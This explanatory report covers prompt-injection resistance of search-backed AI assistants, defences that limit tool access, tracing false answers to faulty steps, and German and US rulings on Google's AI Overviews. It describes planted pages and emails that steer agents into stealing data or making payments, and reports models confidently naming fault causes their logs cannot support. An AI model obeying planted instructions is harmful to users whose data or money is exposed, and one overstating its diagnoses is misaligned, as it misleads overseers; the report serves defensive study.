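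Screening cut the stronger attacker's success rate by about four-fifths for Opus 5, but by less than a tenth for Sonnet 5 with its reasoning turned off. It made no difference in the computer-use test, where only two of 2,800 attempts had succeeded without it. An operator can't assume that a screen that works well with one model will work as well with another.

A safeguard against misuse by users made the Fable 5.1 product more vulnerable to planted text. A separate filter sends requests that might involve cyberattacks to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the test with the stronger attacker, about 64% of requests went to Opus 4.8, and every successful attack came through it. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful injection, though these may have been easier because the filter had removed the suspicious-looking cases. Anthropic says it is working on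 how its filters interact. An operator who chose Fable 5.1 for its resistance to injection could be relying on Opus 4.8 without realizing it.

The browsing result is encouraging: with all safeguards on, none of the 1,100 attempts succeeded, across ten attempts in each of 110 scenarios. As a rule of thumb, if something never happens in *n* independent trials, its true rate is probably below 3/*n*, which here is 3/1,100, or about 0.3%. But ten attempts at the same scenario aren't independent, and counting each scenario once raises the bound to 3/110, or about 2.7%. Neither bound applies to attackers who design their pages specifically to beat Fable 5.1 and its screening.

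Anthropic acknowledges that fixed collections of attacks have a similar weakness, since a model may do well against known attacks and remain open to new ones. On the competition benchmark, for example, The Decoder reported in July that attackers succeeded against Opus 5 within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time. In September, the figure for the same model was 4.8%. By then, Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and was testing Claude models with their handoffs to older models switched on. It isn't clear how much each change contributed.

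On the September version, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1. The rate was 9.2% for the best model from another company, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, and between 24% and 53% for most others. Small differences in test conditions are unlikely to explain a gap this large. Gray Swan tested the other companies' models through their public interfaces, which may have included extra protection, while the Claude models ran without their injection screening.

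Resistance to these attacks has improved since the start of the year. In Anthropic's February tests of Claude Opus 4.6, reported by VentureBeat, a single attack on an agent operating a computer through its screen succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. Within 200 attempts, 78.6% of the attacks had succeeded without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The comparable September figure for Fable 5.1 is two scenarios out of 14, or 14%. The attacker may have changed between the tests, but if it became stronger, as it did in the coding test, the improvement is larger than it looks.

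OpenAI's results suggest that models resist attacks in text from tools less reliably than attacks in text from users. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks but 97.13% of those hidden in outside content, the kind a retrieved page could contain. In August, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) described the same pattern in an earlier model.

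GPT-5.6 Sol's score also varied with the type of tool. Tabbit's *OpenAI system card* (2026) reports that the model scored a perfect 1.000 against injections that arrived through connectors, which link the model to other services, but 0.910 against those that arrived through search and function calls. GPT-6 Sol's 97.13% may come from a different set of attacks, so these scores don't establish that the failure rate fell from 9% to under 3%.

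OpenAI's prompt injection figures can't be compared with Anthropic's. A VentureBeat comparison shows that the two companies use different tests, and that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta each publish different documents. The Gray Swan benchmark is more useful to an operator choosing between companies because it runs the same attacks against all of their models.

It also leaves out attacks that only slant a search-backed answer. Its attacks try to cause irreversible harm, such as stealing data, destroying files or making payments, so a page that merely persuades the model to praise a heater wouldn't count. A model could therefore have an excellent score and still let web pages slant its answers.

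### Can the risk be removed?

The NCSC's David C thinks it's quite possible that prompt injection will never be eliminated the way SQL injection can be. Marking, training and screening all try to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that has none. The Decoder reports that OpenAI conceded a similar point in December 2025. Seven months later, however, the outlet raised the possibility in its coverage of Opus 5 that browser-based injection was solved.

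The newer test results show that the remaining risk can be much smaller than it was when the NCSC article appeared, at least for some models and against the attackers tested. They don't settle the NCSC's argument, which is about guarantees, because the tests only measure how often attacks succeed. A properly written database query blocks an injected command every time, including ones nobody has thought of yet, while a model that has resisted 1,100 attacks may still fail against the next one.

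Whether a small risk is acceptable depends on how often an attacker can try and what a success is worth. The expected damage from one planted page is roughly

*D* = *n* × *q* × *d*

where *n* is the number of times a model reads the page, *q* is the chance that the injection works each time, and *d* is the damage it then does. At the 0.1% rate in the competition test, a page that models read 100,000 times would succeed about 100 times. The attacker pays to write the page only once.

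Approved lists of sites reduce *n*, and the other defences described so far reduce *q*. The NCSC article mainly recommends reducing *d*, using ordinary code to limit what the system can do even if an attacker has completely misled the model. If the application has no function for making payments, the damage from fraudulent payments is zero whatever the value of *q*.

In an NCSC article, David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that can be tricked into using its powers for someone who lacks them. An assistant with access to a mailbox becomes one when it follows instructions in a stranger's email. Programmers can usually fix the confusion in older software, but David C advises them to assume that a language model will be confused and to plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools.

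### Limiting what the system may do

One rule, which the NCSC article credits to an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model handling text from a party should have no more power than that party. A stranger on the internet can't read a company's files, so the assistant shouldn't be able to read them either while a stranger's web page is in its prompt.

Under this rule, if an assistant can read hotel reviews and make bookings, the code would withdraw the booking tool as soon as the first review entered the prompt. The assistant could still recommend a hotel, and the user would book it in a separate step. In a less strict design, the user would set the dates and a maximum price beforehand, and the code would refuse any booking outside those limits. An injected review might still steer the user to the wrong hotel, but the booking couldn't cost more than the user had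 agreed to.

Another design divides the work between two model calls. One reads the untrusted pages and has no tools, while the other has the tools but receives only a restricted reply from the first, such as a date, a number or a choice from a fixed list. A date leaves little room for a planted instruction, but the instruction can still make the date wrong. Separating the calls may also reduce accuracy somewhat, because useful context can get lost between them, as it did in the delegation experiments by Stojanovska and colleagues. Those experiments allowed free-form replies, so a stricter version might lose more.

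The operator is usually in the best position to apply such limits, since it decides which tools and data the model can use, but it also has a commercial reason not to. An assistant that reads email, searches the web and acts on what it finds is more useful than one that stops at each boundary, and customers may not notice the difference in risk. David C sees a precedent in SQL injection, which peaked around 2010, after many websites came to depend on databases without protecting them. Better habits followed only after a decade of breaches. According to the article, a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that can't tolerate the risk that remains after these precautions.

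Asking the user to confirm an action is the most familiar limit, and both the operator and the model provider can build it in. Confirming takes time, and users who see many requests may start approving them without reading.

If the code requires approval for every payment, no text in the prompt can stop the approval request from appearing. If the model decides when to ask, the safeguard depends on the same model the attacker is trying to mislead. Tabbit gives GPT-5.6 Sol's scores for asking as 0.98 for financial actions, 0.99 for other high-risk actions and 0.93 for the rest. Those scores are good for a convenience feature, but a payment system that skipped authorization 2% of the time would be unacceptable.

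Users may also lack the information to decide well. A confirmation box might show a reasonable-looking hotel and price but not the review that led the model to choose that hotel. In EchoLeak, an attacker could have obtained the data without any action by the user, so there was no natural point at which to ask for confirmation.

None of these limits stops a retrieved page from influencing what the answer says. The heater's seller only needs the assistant to recommend the heater, and it can do that even if search is its only tool.

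## Can a wrong answer be traced to the step that caused it?

A wrong answer can often be traced to the step that caused it if someone kept the text the model read. Few of the people affected by a wrong answer have that text, and asking the question again may not retrieve the same text.

### One false sentence, four possible faults

Suppose an assistant tells a user that Larkmoor Dental, an invented clinic, lost its license in 2024. In fact the clinic has held its license throughout. Any of four faults could have produced the sentence:

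1. The model left the town out of its query, and the search returned an accurate article about another clinic with the same name.
2. A newspaper got the story wrong and corrected it a week later.
3. The article opens with the regulator's decision to withdraw the license. Only near the end does it mention that an appeal panel overturned the decision before it took effect. The software cut the article off after the opening.
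4. The regulator merely threatened to withdraw the license. The article was accurate, but the model turned the threat into a fact.

An investigator would start with the text that reached the model. If nothing in it supports the wrong sentence in the answer, the model is at fault. If the text supports the sentence but is about a clinic in another town, the search query is the likely cause. If it is about the right clinic, the investigator has to compare the text with the full page it came from.

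| Fault | Query | Text the model received | Whole page at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | Clinic's name only | Another clinic lost its license | Same |
| Page | Name and town | Regulator withdrew this clinic's license | Same |
| Truncation | Name and town | Regulator withdrew this clinic's license | Also covers the successful appeal |
| Model | Name and town | Regulator threatened to withdraw the license | Same |

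The last column has to show the page as it was when the assistant answered. The newspaper has since corrected its article, so anyone who follows the link today will find a page that contradicts the answer and probably blame the model for the newspaper's mistake.

### What a complete trace contains, and who can get it

A *trace* is the stored record behind one answer. To tell the four faults apart in every case, it would need to contain:

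- the full prompt and output of every model call, including calls the user never saw
- the versions and settings of the model and the search tool
- every query, with the results exactly as the model received them
- a copy of each page as it stood
- the time of each step

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, collected traces close to this standard. They put software between three existing systems and their language models to copy every request and reply. They also kept the tools' inputs, outputs and error messages, and each system's code and configuration. An operator can do much the same for its own application, but the other parties have access to less of this information.

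| Record | User | Operator | Model provider | Person harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and citations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if someone passes them on |
| Full prompt | Own messages | All except what the provider adds | Yes | No |
| Queries | Sometimes | Usually | Yes | No |
| Text the model received | No | Yes with client-side search, usually not in full with server-side | Yes | No |
| Page as it stood | Only with a saved copy | Only with a saved copy | Only with a saved copy | Only with a saved copy |

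*What each party could have afterwards. For the companies, "yes" assumes that they stored the record and haven't deleted it.*

The clinic in the example might have only a customer's screenshot to start with, the kind of evidence used in a Munich court case. A genuine screenshot shows what the assistant displayed but not why, so the clinic would need the companies' cooperation or a court order to learn the cause.

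### Why asking again may not help

Repeating the question may not reproduce a wrong answer. In the meantime, a newspaper may have corrected the article the answer relied on, the search engine may rank another page first, and the provider may have replaced the model. Even if none of this has happened, the answer can differ because the software usually picks each token partly at random. If a false sentence appears in 5% of attempts, the chance of seeing it at least once in 20 attempts is only 64%, so an operator who tries 20 times without seeing it hasn't shown that the user invented it.

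A stored prompt makes a much better test possible, because the investigator can run the model on the same text without searching again. It also allows a check on whether a particular passage mattered. If *x* is the prompt, *z* the passage and *s* the false sentence, the passage's effect is

*P*(*s* | *x*) − *P*(*s* | *x* without *z*)

If the Larkmoor sentence appeared in 18 of 20 runs with the article and in one of 20 without it, the article would almost certainly be part of the cause. This test works only while the provider still offers the same version of the model.

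Citations can't replace this test. A model may cite a page for something it learned in training, as Claude may have done with Claude Shannon's birthplace. It may also take a claim from a blog and cite a newspaper that carries the same story. On request, OpenAI supplies the full list of pages consulted, but even that list doesn't show which sentences each page influenced.

Removing passages one at a time can also mislead. If five pages repeat the same false claim, the claim may stay in the answer when any one of them is removed, so no single page will appear to be the cause. The investigator would have to remove all five together.

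### Finding the faulty step automatically

Even with a good trace, locating a fault by hand is slow. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Who&When, a dataset of 184 failures from 127 systems in which several model-driven components, or agents, share a task. Three experts spent 84 hours labeling the agent and step responsible for each failure, and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels. Where an agent had browsed the web, they had to visit the sites themselves to see whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it.

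The dataset defines the responsible step as the earliest one whose correction would have prevented the failure:

*t*\* = min { *t* : *Z*(*τ*) = 1 and *Z*(*τ*ₜ) = 0 }

Here *τ* is the run as it happened, *τ*ₜ is the same run with step *t* corrected, and *Z* is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. If adding the town to the query would have led to a correct answer about Larkmoor Dental, the query is *t*\*.

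Zhang and colleagues then gave the logs to GPT-4o. The best method named the right agent 53.5% of the time, compared with about 21% for random guessing, but it was barely better than guessing at naming the step. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise in October with newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, which did much better. They also found that small open models contain more information than their answers show. On short traces, Qwen 7B named the right step at most 14% of the time, but a simple classifier that read the model's internal activations got 48%. Outsiders can't use this method on a closed commercial model because they can't access its activations.

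A run often contains several errors. In *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), annotators marked 841 errors in 148 traces of web research and software repair. The error types include poor information retrieval and misread tool output, either of which can make a search-backed answer wrong. A model tested on these traces has to give both the type and the location of an error to score.

Hou, Pitre and colleagues (2026), in *EDGE*, published in September, build on TRAIL by treating errors as chains. From labeled traces, they draw a graph that links error type *A* to error type *B* if *A* usually comes earlier and

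*P*(*B* | *A*) − *P*(*B* | no *A*)

is above a threshold. They test some of the links by repairing *A* and letting a model continue from there, to see whether *B* disappears. To diagnose a trace, a model first lists the errors it finds with the graph as a guide, then looks again for errors that tend to follow from those.

The graph helped models identify types of error more than it helped them locate the errors. On TRAIL's web-research traces, Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 score for error types rose from 33.5% to 42.1%, while its accuracy on locations fell from 35.7% to 30.2%. In the repair test, Hou and colleagues keep every tool's output fixed, so a repaired Larkmoor query would still return the article about the other clinic. The test therefore can't show how a bad search query leads to a false sentence by returning the wrong pages.

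Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) take a simpler approach in *RecordRoute*. They train a program to compare the wording of the steps within each failed run and pick the one most likely to have caused the failure, then classify the error from that step alone. The table compares its accuracy on real failures with the results of the other studies.

| Study | What the method had to find | Comparison | Result |
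|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Step, Who&When | 12% by guessing | 14% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Step, short Who&When traces | About 19% by guessing | 43–52% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Step, long Who&When traces | About 4% by guessing | 25–39% |
| Chen and colleagues | Step, their own traces | 17% from the agents' outputs alone | 30% from full traces |
| Duan and colleagues | Step, the traces of Chen and colleagues | 19% for the best earlier trained method | 27% |
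| Deshpande and colleagues | Type and location, TRAIL | None | 11% |
| Hou and colleagues | Type and location, TRAIL web research | 13.7% without the graph | 15.3% |
| Hou and colleagues | Type and location, TRAIL software repair | 1.4% without the graph | 2.0% |

*The rows for Zheng and colleagues cover five commercial models, and those for Hou and colleagues cover Gemini 2.5 Pro.*

### Are the results good enough to assign blame?

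The best current models pick the wrong step in about half of the short Who&When traces, which average nine steps and are the closest in length to a simple search-backed answer. The scores are imprecise because the percentages that Zheng and colleagues report are based on only 63 short traces and 28 long ones.

Most higher figures come from tests on faults that researchers planted. RecordRoute found the exact step in 90.9% of failures with planted errors, compared with 27.1% of natural ones. Length accounts for some of this gap, since runs with planted errors average six steps and natural failures average 27. Planted errors may also leave more recognizable wording.

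A method can score well without reading the log. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that always naming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time on their data, because that was usually the labeled step. They propose subtracting the score of the best such rule from a method's score before crediting the method with any skill. When they replayed 596 failed customer-service runs, they could confirm a decisive step in only 66. In most of the others, the agent gave up too early. A missed search is similar because the fault is something the model didn't do, so the log contains no wrong action to identify.

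The label also depends on a convention. Suppose the Larkmoor assistant had a separate model call to check facts, and this checker missed the false sentence. Under the Who&When rule, the label still goes to the query, because it was the earliest decisive error. Chen and colleagues would instead label the checker, because the system could have recovered until the checker missed the error. Either rule can help an engineer decide what to fix, but neither was written to decide whether a company took reasonable care, and the query and the checker might belong to different companies.

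Automatic methods are more useful for finding patterns across many failures. All three methods that Zhang and colleagues tested correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures in one system, even though they did poorly on individual cases. An operator could use this information to decide which component to improve. Hou and colleagues themselves warn against treating EDGE's output as a definitive diagnosis of the cause, and they recommend human review.

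### What missing records do to a diagnosis

Chen and colleagues judged that developers couldn't reliably identify the cause of failure in at least 21% of the Who&When cases, because the logs record what the agents wrote but not what they received. Zhu and Pu (2026), in *TelemetrySuffBench*, measured the effect of missing records more directly. They planted faults in 216 simulated workflows, added 96 without faults, and showed five models the same runs with different fields removed.

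With full traces, the models found the exact origin of the fault between 33.8% and 97.2% of the time. Zhu and Pu then removed everything except metadata, such as the type and status of each event and the names and inputs of the tools. The models could still detect nearly every failure, but they located its origin at most 0.5% of the time. In 98% of cases they picked a later symptom instead. This was partly by design, since the faults took effect several steps after they entered the system. But when Zhu and Pu removed the content of the natural failures that Chen and colleagues had collected, the models' accuracy at identifying the decisive step also fell to zero, from between 9.6% and 24.3%.

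Some models name a single cause even when the evidence doesn't identify one. Zhu and Pu built pairs of runs with different faults but identical visible records, and told the models to say so if the evidence was insufficient. In the pairs with the most detail, Claude Opus 5 named a single cause 12.5% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 44.4% and GPT-5.5 87.5%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max did so every time. Asking the models to rule out other explanations first cut the rate to zero for Opus 5 and 13.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but made no difference for DeepSeek or Qwen. An operator who asks a model to explain an incident from a sparse log may get a confident answer that the log can't support.

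### Legal duties to keep logs

The most important general duty to keep logs is in the EU AI Act, but it applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically. Articles 19 and 26 require the provider (who develops the system or sells it under its own name) and the deployer (who uses it) to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise.

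Most search assistants fall outside these rules. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including certain systems for hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement. The list includes an assistant intended to help a judge research facts and law, but not the same assistant when it answers a patient's question about a dentist. A deployer that repurposes another company's system for a high-risk use takes on the provider's stricter obligations, according to *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026).

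None of these logging duties applies yet. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed the rules for most Annex III systems by 16 months, to December 2, 2027. Other high-risk systems, mainly AI built into regulated products, have until August 2028. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) calls the changes largely cosmetic and says they only give Brussels more time. The Act's transparency rules took effect on August 2, 2026, but they require companies to tell people when they are dealing with AI, not to keep traces.

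Even after December 2027, a log that meets the legal requirements may not be enough to identify the cause of a wrong answer. Article 12 defines the logs by their purpose, which is to help identify risks and monitor the system. It sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd. For other systems, it doesn't expressly require the full prompt or copies of retrieved pages. A company might argue that event times, tool names and error codes are enough. From records of that kind, Zhu and Pu's models could detect a failure but not its origin. Six months of logs may also be too little for someone who learns of a false statement a year after the assistant made it.

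### The conflict with privacy

A full trace contains everything the user typed, which may include details of an illness or debt, or a colleague's name. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation bars companies from keeping personal data longer than they need it. A person falsely described in an answer may want the company both to preserve the trace as evidence and to erase the false claim about them.

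Zero data retention agreements protect privacy, but if the provider hasn't stored the exchange, it can't produce a trace, and the operator's records may be the only ones left. With Claude's server-side search, the page text in those records is encrypted, so the operator can't read it but might still be able to send it back and have Claude answer from it again.

Such an agreement doesn't bind the websites that Claude visits. Anthropic warns that publishers may keep any information in a web address that Claude requests, so part of the user's question could remain on a publisher's server after the provider has deleted everything else.

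As a compromise, the operator could remove only some fields, but would have to know in advance which ones an investigation will need. In the simulated workflows, four of the five models located faults at least as well after Zhu and Pu removed the tools' inputs and results, because the evidence was elsewhere in the trace. In the Larkmoor case, the same redaction would delete the query and the article, the records needed to tell the four faults apart.

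## Whose statement is a search-backed answer in court?

A court can assign responsibility for a false answer by asking whose statement it is, without tracing the step that caused the error. If the statement belongs to the people who wrote the retrieved pages, the company that displays it is an intermediary, and many legal systems limit an intermediary's liability. If the statement is the company's own, the company is in much the same position as a newspaper that prints a false story.

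The rulings most directly about search concern Google's AI Overviews. Google generates the overviews with its own model from its own index, so the judges didn't have to divide responsibility among several companies.

### The Munich publishers

On January 20, 2026, a Google search for Verlagshaus24, a publisher's online shop, and the German word for "scam" returned an AI Overview that began with "yes" and described the business as known for dubious practices. Six days later, another overview reported "indications" of scams. Between them, the overviews accused the publisher of luring customers into subscription traps, sending bills based on phone calls that never took place, withholding digital content that customers had paid for, and changing names to make itself hard to identify. Google's autocomplete had suggested adding "scam" to the company's name.

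Both overviews cited an article in which a law firm warned about a different company. The article mentioned neither the publisher nor the subsidiary that joined its lawsuit. Nobody established whether the search had returned pages about the wrong company or the model had confused two companies. The publishers had no trace, only emailed copies of the overviews and a printout of a results page. The court accepted these as evidence that Google had displayed the text.

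Their lawyers complained on February 2. Google replied the same day that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address, and referred them to an online form. They submitted the form, but a search on February 10 still produced similar text. On February 24, Google asked for more information. Later overviews included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company.

On May 28, Munich's regional court, LG München I (2026), ordered Google not to repeat most of the statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The order is a preliminary injunction, which German courts grant in a fast procedure where each side has to show that its facts are credible but doesn't have to prove them fully. The case was only about stopping the statements, not about compensation.

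### Google's defence

In Germany, a person or company can demand an end to a violation of its rights even if the other party isn't at fault. A *direct interferer* causes the violation itself, while an *indirect interferer* contributes to someone else's. In 2018, the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, treated search engines as indirect interferers because they only help users find other people's pages. They don't have to check those pages in advance and must act only when a specific complaint alerts them to an obvious violation.

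Google wanted the same treatment for AI Overviews. It argued that an overview automatically displays information from third parties, that users can tell this from the links, and that the publishers' complaint hadn't shown an obvious violation. It also submitted negative customer reviews to show that the accusations had some basis. Finally, it said that a revision through machine learning had removed the disputed text, so there was nothing left to prohibit.

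The last argument failed because Google couldn't rule out that its algorithms would produce the statements again. Under German law, it could have removed that risk by signing an undertaking to pay a penalty for any repetition, but it hadn't signed one.

### Why the overview counted as Google's own statement

An ordinary results page lists links and short extracts. These overviews opened with "yes", summarized the accusations, listed the typical features of the supposed scam, and advised readers what to do. None of the linked pages organized the material this way. LG München I concluded that Google's AI had evaluated the results and written its own answer.

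The court gave most weight to the fact that some of the claims first appeared in the overview and were in none of the linked pages. No page connected the publisher with the companies accused of running subscription traps or reported that the publisher kept switching between their names.

Google's control of the system also counted against it. Google had introduced the AI, offered it to users, and was the only party with influence over its algorithms. It could also check what the AI wrote. The 2018 ruling excused search engines partly because they have no contact with the people who write the pages they list, but Google can check an overview just by comparing it with the pages it draws on. Xu and colleagues had software make this comparison on a large scale, so what the court asked for is feasible. But the comparison only catches claims that the pages don't support, so it misses false claims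 that the overview repeats from a page.

The court was also concerned that the publishers could be left with nobody to hold responsible if Google were only an intermediary. They couldn't sue the law firm for a connection that its article never made. Google would only have to act on obvious violations, and a false link between two companies may not be obvious until someone investigates.

Google replied that liability could make AI in search unworkable, but the court found that the company hadn't backed this up. The 2018 ruling had protected search engines because people can't use the internet without them. The Munich judges thought people could do without overviews, since the links already make the web searchable.

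### Why the links didn't protect Google

At the hearing, Google argued that users know they shouldn't trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court accepted that users might be able to check, but said this doesn't excuse the original statement. It relied on German press law, which protects people against false headlines even if the article inside the paper corrects them, because some readers see only the front page. The overview likewise made sense on its own and carried no warning that it might be unreliable, so readers had little reason to check it. The court added that the feature would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it if users had to open every link before believing an overview.

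Checking the sources might not have helped in this case. A reader who opened the first one would have found an article about a company with another name. But the overview had said that the publisher operated under several names, so the mismatch could have looked like confirmation. Oumi's test of AI Overviews showed that links are an unreliable safeguard in general.

### How far the Munich ruling goes

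The ruling leaves some doubt about whether an overview has to invent something before it becomes Google's own statement. The court's emphasis on claims found in no source suggests that it does. But Google also lost over statements that may have come from real customer reviews, such as claims that the publisher couldn't be reached by phone and demanded payment from people who had already paid. The court held that Google had adopted these claims by putting them in words the reviewers hadn't used. If rewording is enough, the ruling covers almost every sentence in an overview, rather than only the minority of claims that the cited pages don't support.

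The court also left open when Google's duty to check begins. It said one might consider requiring a check only after a complaint, but it didn't need to decide because the publishers had complained twice. But it rejected Google's view that the duty should cover only obvious violations. *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), by the law firm Grünecker, suggests this may matter more to search companies than whose statement an overview is, because they would have to compare a disputed overview with its sources whenever someone complains.

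The publishers didn't win automatically, even for Google's own statements. Google had to show that the most damaging factual claims were true, and anonymous reviews weren't enough. But the court didn't consider the claim about working with a debt collection agency damaging enough to shift the burden of proof to Google, and the publishers hadn't shown that it was false. The court also refused to ban a sentence that appeared in neither overview and that readers could at most have inferred.

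The court classified "known for dubious practices" as an opinion, which the German constitution protects strongly. But it gave Google's freedom of expression little weight, partly because the opinion was based on a false fact and partly because an algorithm had produced it. The court therefore treated the overview as Google's statement when deciding liability, but hardly as an expression of anyone's beliefs when weighing free speech. That may be defensible, since Google offers overviews as a business and doesn't necessarily hold the opinions in them. However, it would give AI-written criticism less protection than the same criticism from a journalist.

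The ruling may not stand. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* says Google can appeal, and MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims* (2026) reported in mid-June that the company was contesting it.

### The Berlin perfume case

Four days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court, LG Berlin II (2026), took a very different view of the same product. It refused a perfume company's request for a preliminary injunction under trademark and competition law. The company had objected to Google's answers to people who asked for "scent twins", cheaper perfumes that imitate well-known ones. AI Overviews and Google's AI Mode, which answers questions in a chat, had named sellers of imitations of the company's brands and linked to their websites.

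To infringe a trademark, a company has to use it in its own commercial communication, such as advertising. It also needs some control over the use, because a court can't sensibly order someone to stop something they can't control. The EU's Court of Justice had already applied these rules to Google in 2010, when it held that Google didn't itself use a trademark by letting advertisers choose it as a keyword, even though they paid Google for the service.

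The Berlin judges extended this reasoning to AI-written text. They described the overview as a new format for search results and said that a reasonably attentive user would recognize it as a summary of other people's pages, so Google didn't have to distance itself from the content. They also found that Google had no decisive influence over the content of the answers, because it depended on which published information matched the user's question. The company had offered no evidence that Google favored its advertisers. Even when Google showed advertisements for imitations above the overview, the judges didn't consider the brand names part of Google's own advertising.

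The competition claim failed because Google does not sell perfume. An overview might help sellers of imitations, but only as a side effect, because Google had no contract with them for the mentions and earned nothing from the links in the text.

The perfume company had also said it wasn't accusing Google of ignoring a complaint about someone else's violation. The decision therefore doesn't establish that Google can leave an unlawful overview online after learning about it.

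### Do the two rulings conflict?

| | Munich | Berlin |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | The overview falsely linked a publisher to scams | The answers named brands alongside cheaper imitations |
| Legal question | Who is responsible for the statement? | Did Google use the trademarks in its own commercial communication, or compete unfairly? |
| How users see the text | As a self-contained answer | As a summary of search results |
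| Who determines what it says | Google, through its algorithms | The third parties who published the information |
| Failure to act on a complaint | Counted against Google | Not part of the case |
| Outcome | Injunction mostly granted | Injunction refused |

The outcomes are compatible because being responsible for what a text says and using a trademark in business are separate legal questions. A newspaper that prints a list of perfume imitations is the list's author, but it isn't using the perfume brands to sell newspapers. Similarly, if the Munich judges had heard the perfume case and treated the list as Google's own statement, Google could still have won. *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026), by the law firm SKW Schwarz, argues for this reason that the decisions don't necessarily contradict each other.

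The courts' reasoning is harder to reconcile, because they disagree about how people read overviews and how much control Google has over them. These are largely factual questions that don't depend on whether a case is about trademarks or reputation. If the Munich judges had accepted that users see an overview as a summary of other people's pages, and that Google has no decisive influence over it, they would probably have treated Google as an indirect interferer. The publishers would have had to show that their complaint revealed an obvious violation.

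The most important difference between the cases, as The Decoder's *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format* points out, is that the Munich case involved invented facts and the Berlin case an accurate summary. But both courts went further than the facts of their cases required. The Munich court also held Google responsible for claims that may have come from real reviews, and the Berlin court said that users would recognize the text as a summary even if it didn't expressly refer to its sources.

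The evidence about how these systems work supports Munich's position on control. The Decoder argues that the provider chooses the model, sets its parameters and decides how the answer appears. Amani and colleagues found that replacing a block of instructions changed how often some models searched, which affects what they read. Still, a provider can control a system without choosing each sentence, and Google could say, with some justification, that nobody there decided to connect the publisher with a scam. Berlin's point is also stronger in trademark law, where the question is whether Google directed the use of a particular brand name.

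How users read overviews is an empirical question, but neither judgment cites a survey. Both courts imagined a reasonable reader and reached opposite conclusions. Grünecker finds Berlin's approach closer to how AI-assisted search works in practice and to the traditional separation of publishers from intermediaries. It also warns that treating every generated answer as the provider's own could push companies to remove too much. That is a real drawback, but Berlin's approach has the opposite one, since it leaves unclear whom the publishers could have sued.

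### The Frankfurt surgeons

An earlier German case shows how much the rest of an overview can matter. A group of doctors objected to an overview about penis enlargement surgery that described the internal part of the penis as "severed" and shifted outward. Surgeons cut only the ligaments that hold it in place. According to PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons AI Overview lawsuit*, the doctors feared that this description would frighten patients away. They argued that Google was abusing its dominant position in the search market.

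The Frankfurt Regional Court rejected their application on September 10, 2025. The next lines of the overview correctly explained that surgeons loosen the ligaments, so the text as a whole wasn't false. But the court considered it entirely possible for a false overview to unlawfully obstruct a business. It also doubted that Google had as little influence over the text as the company claimed, and said Google couldn't disown a summary simply because the material came from other sites. heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI* describes the decision as opening a way for companies to challenge false AI texts under competition law.

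The Frankfurt and Munich decisions are consistent in how they treat context. A correction inside the overview protected Google in Frankfurt, but the linked pages didn't protect it in Munich, even though they would have shown that the claims had no support. This distinction is sensible because anyone who reads the overview can see a correction within it. The Frankfurt court also found that overviews make people less likely to click on the results below, which weakens the argument that users will check for themselves.

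A 2025 German copyright ruling held that the operators of a language model are liable for outputs that infringe copyright because they control the process, according to a summary in Bavaria's legal database (Gesetze Bayern, 2025). That control can pass to a user who provokes the output, but not to one who only writes a simple prompt. By that standard, a search for a company's name and "scam" would probably not make the user responsible, especially when Google had suggested the word. But copyright and reputation are different areas of law, and a court might treat a deliberately leading question differently.

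### Section 230 in the United States

American courts face a similar question under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. It bars them from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information from "another information content provider." The statute defines a content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. A company that runs an online service can therefore also be a content provider for information it helps create.

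Section 230 clearly covers ordinary search results. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a man sued because Google's extract from a legal website placed the words "indecency with a child" next to the name of his lawsuit. The words came from an unrelated case that the website listed next to his, and Google's extract separated the two only with an ellipsis. A federal appeals court ruled that Section 230 protected Google, even though it had kept the result up after the man complained.

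Google's extract and the Munich overview both wrongly joined two unrelated matters. But all the words in the extract came from the website, whereas Google's model wrote the overview's sentences. Whether Section 230 protects sentences written by a model is an open question. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated content might fall outside the law's protection. His remark has no legal force, and the Court decided the case without ruling on Section 230.

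In the invented Larkmoor Dental example, if a newspaper wrongly reported that the clinic had lost its license and the model repeated it, the operator could argue that the information came from the newspaper. If the newspaper reported only a threat to withdraw the license and the model said the clinic had lost it, no other content provider supplied the false part. The statute's words "in whole or in part" would then favor the clinic.

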